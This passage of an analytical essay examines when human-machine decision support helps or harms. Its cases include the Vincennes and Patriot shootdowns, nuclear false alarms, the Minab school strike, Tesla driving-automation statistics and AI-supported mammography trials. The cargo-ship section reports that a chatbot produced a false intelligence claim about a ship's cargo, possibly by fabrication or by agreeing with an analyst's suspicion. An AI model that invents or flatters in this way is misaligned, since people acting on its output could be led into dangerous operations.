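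A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that stress and expectation had distorted what the coordinator perceived. They called this "scenario fulfillment," meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously fitted the evidence to that belief. The explanation is plausible, but it could explain almost any misreading in battle, and it does not account for the particular numbers.

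The investigators also suggested a simpler mistake, that the coordinator had confused distance with altitude or that colleagues had heard the distances he called out as altitudes. He reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet for every mile it travelled, and he remembered it at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Taking miles for thousands of feet would produce exactly these figures.

*The Vincennes incident* examines a third possible source of the confusion, a change in the number that the computer used to track Flight 655. The airliner was first 4474, but the system soon changed its number to 4131. The number 4474 later belonged to a different aircraft 110 miles away. Anyone who still looked up the airliner as 4474 could have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

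Some evidence supports this. About two minutes before the missiles struck, one operator selected the aircraft numbered 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Crew members recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for Flight 655, whose recorded speed was about 380. However, 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, before the reports of a descent that reached Rogers. The official investigation rejected the idea that two aircraft had shared a number, but its finding covered only 4131, so it did not rule out a mistake over the old number, 4474.

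More than one of these explanations may be true. A mix-up over distance would best explain the rate of descent, while stress and expectation would help explain why nobody corrected it. Some of the false memories may have formed afterwards. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

#### How much the altitude mattered

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports influenced the decision to fire. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been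 his only source of information.

David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its path and partly because it was not emitting signals from a fighter's radar. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the plane had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Two of his crew thought it was one of the regular flights that sailors associated with the pilgrimage to Mecca. They say they told an officer, who did not recall hearing this. Carlson's decision was easier because his ship was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

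Crowe defended Aegis, saying the Navy had never claimed it could identify types of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the system identified Flight 655 as civilian. But Crowe also wanted better displays that separated the most important information from the rest. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the listening area follow the selected aircraft. These proposals suggest that the design contributed to the mistake, even though the sensors were accurate.

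### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

People on the *Vincennes* misread correct data from their machine, whereas Patriot's own classification was wrong, and people accepted it or failed to stop it. Patriot's software compared an object's movement and other signals with stored descriptions of threats and showed the crew the result. A British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and that Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile was broader than the war in Iraq required. The crew had about a minute to decide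 whether the object on their screen was an incoming missile.

Patriot had several modes. In semi-automatic mode, it identified threats and an operator decided whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fired unless an operator stopped it. Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. But in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved the attack on a wrongly identified target. That was a commission error if other evidence was available to the crew, though a crew with a failed transponder and no time to ask anyone would have had little such evidence.

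The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found a series of human and technical failures, and criticised the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software as badly suited to the mission. The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, and a rule that is safe in those conditions can be dangerous when almost every object in the sky is friendly. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Misclassifying only one sortie in 4,500 as a missile would have produced about as many false missiles as real ones.

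John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent decades working on Patriot and studied the shootdowns for the Army. Like Bainbridge, he criticised designers for giving too little thought to what automation leaves operators to do. He also found the training inadequate because it drilled crews in routines and gave them little practice in judging unclear situations. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the official procedure. Patriot's reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it and fire early.

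The Navy's Aegis system has automatic functions similar to Patriot's, but Kahn and colleagues describe how Navy training put more weight on the crew's own decisions and warned that identification equipment could malfunction. The *Vincennes* crew still shot down Flight 655. They needed to pay more attention to the computer's record, whereas the Patriot crews needed to doubt the computer's classification, so general advice to trust automation more, or less, would have helped one group and harmed the other.

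### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, acting on a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not specify what the ship was really carrying.

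According to Hindustan Times, the mistake began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which hid the claim's origin.

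Commanders treated the report as accurate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They cancelled the operation after discovering that AI had produced the report's contents, and the ship continued its voyage.

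It is not known which chatbot the analyst used, whether it was a commercial or a government product, or what the analyst asked it. A former official told CNN that the government's own tools were mostly copies of commercial ones. The chatbot may have misread an entry, connected unrelated records or made something up. A leading question could also have prompted it to agree with a suspicion the analyst already had. These problems would need different remedies, and the published accounts don't show which occurred.

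Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but nobody has said whether the analyst skipped a check or made one and was still persuaded. It doesn't describe the commanders well, because they apparently did not know they were relying on AI.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. Her point is a reason for caution about the more dramatic accounts, since an analyst could have misread a manifest without a chatbot.

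One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship would certainly have caused a serious dispute, but how China would have responded is unknown. CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before, but gave no details that would show how common they are.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of major American operations against Iran, a missile struck an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reports an estimated death toll of nearly 200, including 120 children. Keating reports that more than 150 people died, most of them children.

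American intelligence still listed the building as a naval facility belonging to an elite branch of Iran's military. In 2019 an analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database that staff use to develop targets, and the note never reached military commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database. People familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry gave reporters this account anonymously.

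Here a person had more accurate information than the machine but could not correct the machine's data through the tool. If the analyst assumed that a remark in one system would reach the people using another, the analyst misunderstood how the systems worked. The planners never saw the remark, so they could not weigh it against the database. Training them to question automated advice might not have been enough, because they were not aware of any disagreement to resolve.

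The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in 2020 that the database had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. According to the Los Angeles Times, a Pentagon targeting document revised in April 2026 still treated MIDB as the authoritative source, including for lists of places that forces must not strike.

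Keeping such a database current takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff began updating several thousand targets there, and the most important ones took more than a year. Officials can also vet targets by checking the intelligence behind them and looking at new imagery. The Pentagon's guidance describes vetting as optional, although a former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a war. Central Command did vet targets before the attack on Iran, and one of the most important questions for the inquiry is how the school got through vetting.

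#### The uncertain role of AI

Much of the debate about Minab concerns Maven Smart System, Palantir software that American commanders use to manage information and plan operations. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that the school was among 1,000 targets struck on the first day, in a barrage that Maven made possible. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch out-of-date information. Palantir has denied that its software was to blame.

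No published report shows that AI chose the school. The wrong database entry existed before the war, and planners could have used it to order the same strike without AI. But if staff expected Maven to catch outdated data, that expectation could have made the error more likely to go uncorrected, because each person would have had less reason to check the age of the imagery. Palantir later changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, which suggests that the earlier version did not do so, or did not do it well enough.

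The head of Central Command appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. The general submitted the findings in April 2026, but in June they were still under review and unpublished. President Trump said that month that it might never be possible to determine fault, and that he did not think the United States was to blame. Without the full findings, outsiders cannot tell how much weight to give to Maven, the vetting or the missing link between databases.

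### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning systems have to detect an event that has never happened, so nearly every alarm they give will be false. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks from the air and space, showed a large Soviet missile strike because data from a training tape had entered the live system. The computers displayed the simulated attack correctly, but nothing on the officers' screens marked it as an exercise. The officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

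On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. It had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false and did not report it as an attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches.

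People often cite Petrov as proof that a human should make the final decision. His judgement was sound, but he doubted the machine partly because of how he expected an enemy to behave. The *Vincennes* crew's mistake also rested partly on such an expectation, which made them doubt a harmless explanation. Petrov later said he had been far from certain, and another officer with the same information might have passed the warning on.

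#### How likely is an alarm to be right?

Petrov's doubts can be put in numbers. The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

**Illustration.** Suppose that the chance of an attack during a given period is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks, and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of periods without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is right is

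(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 percent

Over ten million such periods, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also give 9,999 false alarms, so only 990 of its 10,989 alarms would be real.

An operator who knows only that the system is "99 percent accurate" could easily conclude that an alarm is 99 percent likely to be right. That conclusion would be wrong, even though the system is working properly and its false alarm rate is low, because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

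If a second, equally good warning system with independent errors also raises an alarm, the chance of an attack rises from 9 to about 99 percent. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. NORAD's officers made this kind of check when they contacted the radar stations. Another screen showing the same training tape would not have been an independent check, and neither were the repeated statements by several people on the *Vincennes* that the aircraft was an F-14.

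The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. If the chance is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000, the same alarm is about 91 percent likely to be right. A warning during a crisis therefore deserves more weight, and intelligence about a possible attack made the *Vincennes* crew's suspicion reasonable. But an exaggerated fear of attack can also make weak evidence seem conclusive.

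A 9 percent chance of a nuclear attack would still be an emergency. The calculation is a reason to look for independent evidence before acting, not to ignore the alarm. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not specify what information those humans will see or how much time they will have to question it.

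### Would faster analysis prevent more mistakes?

The American military has pressed for wider use of AI partly because it can speed up decisions on the battlefield. There is also a serious humanitarian argument for wider use, because faster analysis can give people more time to think and software can compare far more records than any team of analysts. People working by hand left the entry for the school in Minab uncorrected for years.

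According to the Los Angeles Times, software might have helped by comparing the targeting database with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging any site where they disagreed for a person to check. The Pentagon introduced an effort of this kind, using AI agents, in June 2026. On the *Vincennes*, the computer already had the correct altitude, so even a simple automatic "climbing" label on the large screens would have contradicted the shouted reports in time. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis's long-range radar normally gave crews more time to decide, but could not do so that close to an airport.

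Some threats leave no time for a slower process. A Patriot crew facing a real ballistic missile may have only seconds to respond, and waiting for confirmation would endanger other people.

Software that compares the military's existing beliefs with a public map would have helped at Minab. A tool that proposes new targets more quickly, or a chatbot that draws new conclusions for an analyst, instead adds to the beliefs that somebody has to check. At half an hour each, checking the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran would take 500 hours of work. Commanders could use the time that AI saves to make these checks or to strike more targets.

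Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected members of Hamas. They reportedly did so despite evidence that the system was wrong in as many as 10 percent of cases. Israel's military disputes this account and says the system only helps analysts organise information.

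No public figures show whether AI has reduced mistaken attacks overall. An operation that AI prevented would rarely make the news, so the overall effect cannot be judged from the known failures. But supporters of faster analysis have not produced a comparison of error rates either, and the argument that AI protects civilians is much stronger for tools that look for mistakes than for tools that add targets. Even a checking tool needs a source of information other than the one it is checking. Maven's new review would have caught the mistake at Minab only if it had used sources other than the database that still listed the school as a naval facility.

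## When does decision support bring no net benefit?

Whether a system does more good than harm depends on how many errors its advice corrects and how many it causes.

### A simple test

Suppose that a person and a machine judge the same cases, and that each answer is either right or wrong. Four numbers describe the pair:

- *H* is the chance that the person is right alone
- *M* is the chance that the machine is right alone
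- *a* is the chance that right advice corrects a person who would have been wrong
- *b* is the chance that wrong advice misleads a person who would have been right.

Advice matters only where the person and the machine would have given different answers. If their errors are independent, the gain in accuracy over the person alone is

gain = (1 − *H*)*Ma* − *H*(1 − *M*)*b*

Take a person who is right 90 percent of the time and a machine that is right 85 percent of the time. Over 10,000 cases, their separate answers would divide like this:

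| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 7,650 | 1,350 |
| Person wrong | 850 | 150 |

If *a* is 0.6, the advice corrects the person in 510 of the 850 cases that only the machine got right. If *b* is 0.3, it also misleads the person in 405 of the 1,350 cases that only the person got right, and accuracy rises to 91.05 percent. If *b* is 0.5, it misleads the person in 675 of those cases, and accuracy falls to 88.35 percent. The same machine can therefore help one person but harm another who is equally skilled but more easily misled. With *a* at 0.6, the advice makes no net difference to accuracy when *b* is about 0.38.

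Rearranging the formula shows that advice helps when

*a* ÷ *b* > [*H* ÷ (1 − *H*)] ÷ [*M* ÷ (1 − *M*)]

In this example the right-hand side is about 1.6, so right advice must be at least 1.6 times as persuasive as wrong advice. If the person cannot tell right advice from wrong, *a* equals *b* and the gain becomes *a*(*M* − *H*). The person then benefits only if the machine is better than they are, and in that case they would do even better by always following it.

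The scores in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment imply an *a* of about 0.46 and a *b* of about 0.31. With those values, a chatbot that was right on more than about 36 percent of the puzzles would have raised the average score. This threshold is low because people did badly alone. For an expert who is right 90 percent of the time and responds to advice in the same way, the machine would have to be right more than about 86 percent of the time to improve the expert's score.

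### Shared errors, rare events and unequal costs

People and machines often find the same cases hard. Suppose the machine in the first example is wrong in half of the 1,000 cases that the person gets wrong. The number of cases it can correct then falls from 850 to 500, and the number it can spoil falls from 1,350 to 1,000. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.3, the advice corrects 300 cases and spoils 300, so the gain disappears. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes a term for such correlated errors in its mathematical limits on what a team can achieve.

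Shared errors also make agreement less informative than it seems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve average performance. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own.

The formula also assumes that if both members of a pair start with wrong answers, their final answer will also be wrong. However, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when a pair chooses among several categories, their conversation may lead them to one that neither had proposed at first.

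Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the target is rare. If ten people in 1,000 have a disease, declaring everybody healthy is 99 percent accurate. Evaluators therefore have to test for net benefit separately among the sick and the healthy. Suppose that a doctor working alone finds eight of the ten and raises no false alarms, and that a machine flags 80 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy. On average, the machine will flag 1.6 of the two patients the doctor missed, and if the doctor accepts 60 percent of those flags, about one extra patient gets a diagnosis. But the machine also flags 99 healthy people. If the doctor accepts only one in 20 of those flags, that adds about five false alarms.

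The machine may still be worth having even though accuracy has fallen. In this example, it is worth having if missing the disease is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases of an often fatal cancer, but they might not accept them from a warning that makes a car brake hard on a busy motorway.

### Better than the person, or better than both?

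A positive gain means only that the pair beats the person alone. Complementarity is a harder test because the pair must beat both the person alone and the machine alone. Suppose the person is right 80 percent of the time and the machine 95 percent, with *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.3 as before. The pair is right 90.2 percent of the time, so a study that compared it only with the person would show a large improvement. But the machine alone would make about half as many mistakes as the pair. For the pair to match the machine, the person would have to accept more than 85 percent of its useful corrections.

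*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of this question before generative AI became common. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well the person, the AI and the pair performed. To allow comparison across tasks, results are expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of the scores. On average, the pair scored 0.64 higher than the person alone but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

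The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks and shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

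Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The formula supports this. If errors were independent, people could have reached 69 percent accuracy on the reviews by accepting 78 percent of the AI's corrections at random. Nobody could have reached 90 percent on the birds that way, because accepting corrections at random from a less accurate AI lowers a person's accuracy. The people classifying birds must have accepted at least 65 percent of the useful corrections, even if they never accepted a wrong one.

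The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions with a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images, although that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

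Results differ greatly between experiments, and the average may depend on the period. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed their earlier review with one that updates itself. They used AI agents to find, read and combine 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As of 26 October 2026, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Newer AI has not removed the problem, at least in published experiments. As machines improve, they are more often the better of the two, which gives people more opportunities to override a correct answer.

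Pairs did better where the person and the AI divided the work, compared with both the person alone and whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone, unlike in the earlier review. Neither finding establishes cause and effect, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so most of this research still cannot show whether the person added anything. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, which they call a sanity check and not a full test of its reliability.

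People and machines can do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order, either with advice from a conventional optimisation algorithm or after a language model had first worked on that advice. Participants using the language model scored about 10 percent higher on average than the better of two alternatives: people with only the algorithm, and the language model without people.

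The right comparison for a decision support system depends on what would happen without it. If the law or safety requires a person to decide, the system should be judged by whether it improves that person's decisions. If the machine could do the job alone and the pair does worse, keeping a person involved needs a justification other than performance. The realistic alternative may also be something other than one person or the machine alone. For example, many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every scan, so a new system has to be compared with two radiologists.

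### The claim that Autosteer cut crashes by 40 percent

Driving has no list of right answers, so researchers compare crash rates. NHTSA (2017) reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. For the periods before and after installation, it divided the number of crashes in which an airbag inflated by the miles the cars had driven.

The agency did not publish the data, but a statistics company sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received them in November 2018. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation from these data.

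| Cars | Number | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage at installation known | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Treated as having Autosteer from new | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| Gap in the mileage around installation | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| No mileage recorded before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
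| All, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The bottom row gives 1.33 crashes per million miles before installation and 0.81 after, a fall of 39 percent. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes involved cars for which NHTSA counted no earlier miles. For another 8,881 cars, NHTSA left out the miles driven between the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after it. Those miles came to 2.6 times as many as it had counted before installation for those cars. Both choices made the earlier crash rate look too high.

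For the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is better evidence than NHTSA's total, but it does not establish that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. Quality Control Systems Corp. doubted even these records, partly because cars with higher mileage appeared less likely to have crashed. The data also leave out cars scrapped before Autosteer arrived. Some of the miles before Autosteer were driven without other safety features, including automatic emergency braking, that were introduced during that period.

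The answer depends largely on the missing miles. If half of the miles in the gap were driven before installation and half after, the 5,714 and 8,881 cars together would have had about 0.72 crashes per million miles before installation and 0.75 after, which is practically no change. The real split is unknown, and Quality Control Systems Corp. showed that the gap was not random.

NHTSA could have run a better study by comparing these cars with the same models that never had Autopilot, but it asked Tesla only about cars that did. Autocar reported that NHTSA responded to the reanalysis by saying it was reviewing the report "with interest". The agency had already described its own assessment as "cursory". The 40 percent figure should not be used to judge Autopilot.

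### Emergency braking and partial automation

Insurers' records allow a fairer comparison because they include cars of the same model with and without a feature. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) summarises two studies of Nissan and BMW cars, one using insurance claims and the other using police reports of crashes in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022.

Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking clearly helped. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with these systems had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles and 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes per car. In BMWs and Minis, these claims fell by 13 percent. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* adds that braking systems that recognise pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 27 percent.

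Partial automation, or Level 2, brought no further significant reduction in claims for either make. In police reports, Rogues with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with none of these features, and 44 percent fewer crashes that began with leaving the lane. But the reductions were just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system and it often cannot steer at all. They were also largest in the dark, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which probably explains part of the difference.

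The records do not show whether the system was on during a crash, and the cars are now old, so a newer system could be better. An earlier analysis of the Tesla Model S, which IIHS published in 2018, found that Autopilot lowered collision claims but had no other added benefit. Together, these studies give little reason to think that partial automation prevents crashes, but they do not show that it increases them.

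The difference between the two technologies fits the test above. Emergency braking leaves the driver's work unchanged and acts only when a collision seems close, so it adds a second chance without much effect on *H*. Partial automation takes over the steering for long periods, and drivers who stop watching become worse at catching its mistakes, so its benefits have to make up for that loss. NHTSA (2024) identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. These crashes are evidence of real harm, but calculating the net effect would also require a count of the crashes Autopilot prevented.

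### Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving

Tesla publishes far more favourable figures for its newer system. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that the headline figure was 5.3 million miles per crash with FSD in use. Tesla's estimate for the average US driver, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), was one major collision every 660,000 miles, which is eight times as many collisions per mile.

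Factors other than FSD explain much of this gap. Tesla reports that its cars went 855,000 miles between major collisions when people drove them manually without active safety features such as automatic braking. That is about 30 percent further than its figure for the average driver.

The two sides of the comparison also count different events. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which Senators Markey and Blumenthal, relying partly on a Reuters investigation, listed four problems:

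- Tesla counted its own crashes mainly by whether an airbag inflated, but took the national rate from crashes after which a vehicle was towed, which include milder ones.
- It compared fairly new cars with a national fleet that is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.
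- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

Tesla replies on its website that, among the federal sources, records of towed vehicles most closely match the crash severity it tracks. It accepts that its assumptions could raise or lower the national figure, and considers the comparison with other Teslas the most direct. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman credits Tesla for counting crashes regardless of blame but thinks the comparison overstates FSD's advantage.

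The comparison among Teslas is better. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, reports major collision rates 40 to 69 percent lower with FSD than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. It separates the results by road type. But Tesla states that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or difficult situations such as roadworks, and that the results are not causal estimates.

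Drivers' choice of when to use FSD could greatly affect how safe it appears. Suppose that FSD makes no difference to safety, and that on one type of road a car crashes once every four million miles in easy conditions and once every million in hard ones. If 90 percent of FSD miles were driven in easy conditions, compared with half of manual miles, FSD would appear to reduce crashes per mile by 48 percent. The real effect of this choice is unknown, and Tesla's figures are compatible with a large benefit, a small one or possibly none.

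Tesla's European tests cannot settle whether FSD brings a net benefit. Its engineers drove more than 793,000 miles with no collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. At the collision rate Tesla gives for the average American driver, the chance of covering that distance without a major collision would be about 30 percent.

All these figures describe a driver and FSD together. Even a perfect comparison would not show how much of the safety came from the driver's corrections, so it also would not show how the system would perform with fewer corrections.

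### Two generations of computer-aided mammography

Medicine has better evidence, including a very large randomised trial. It also widely adopted an earlier technology before anyone had shown that it worked.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious areas, and a radiologist decided whether each one needed further examination. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74 percent of Medicare's screening mammograms.

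*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with detection software and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologists caught, was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, was 91.6 percent with it and 91.4 percent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. The technology cost more than $400 million a year.

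The comparison was not randomised, but 107 of the radiologists had worked both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, but it fits earlier research in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible abnormality if the software had not marked it.

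Early laboratory studies had made the software look good because they measured how many cancers it could mark. That is close to measuring *M* alone and leaves out how radiologists would respond. Even on the most optimistic view, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women and place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. If radiologists dismissed 99 percent of the false marks and wrongly acted on the rest, they would order as many as 20 to 40 unnecessary examinations for each extra cancer.

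The newer evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

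Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
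| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the detection rates in the first row, which come from an earlier stage of the trial. Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" because the trial found 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more. AI-supported screening was therefore not much worse on this measure and may have been better.

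The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but extra detections raise sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same, because sensitivity appears to have been calculated as cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus interval cancers. The AI group had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have become apparent before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, and most were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and the trial does not yet show how many.

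### Why the second system did better

The newer software is much better at reading mammograms, which must explain part of the difference, but it was also used differently. The older system marked scans that a radiologist would read anyway, so it could help only through the radiologist's response to each mark. MASAI's AI also selected the scans for which a second reader would be most useful. That selection took effect without anyone having to be persuaded, and false marks mattered less because the AI had already separated most low-risk scans from the rest.

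An error by the AI also had a limited effect. If it gave a cancer a low score, the scan had no second reader, but one radiologist still read it. The low score might have made that radiologist less alert. This division of work resembles the one associated with better results in *AutoAnalysis*. However, MASAI compared whole systems, so it cannot show how much of the result came from the sorting, the marks or the quality of the software.

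The result may not apply to a clinic where a single radiologist reads every scan, because there is no second reading to eliminate. It may also not apply to every version of the software. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of cancers found by screening, while an older one gave it to 87.1 percent. Both gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the scans for the other 55 percent.

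### When saved time is worth new errors

A system can be worthwhile without improving accuracy if the time it saves is valuable enough. Many screening programmes are short of radiologists, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out. With 44 percent less reading, the same staff could in principle read about 1.8 times as many mammograms.

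Suppose 100 patients with a serious disease are waiting for their scans to be read, and doctors have time to read only 60 before it is too late for treatment. If the doctors are right 90 percent of the time, they help 54 patients. With a tool that lets them read all 100 scans at 85 percent accuracy, they would help 85. If they already had time to read all 100, they would help 90 without the tool and 85 with it. Whether a faster but less accurate tool helps therefore depends on whether doctors are really short of time, and on what staff do with the time they gain.

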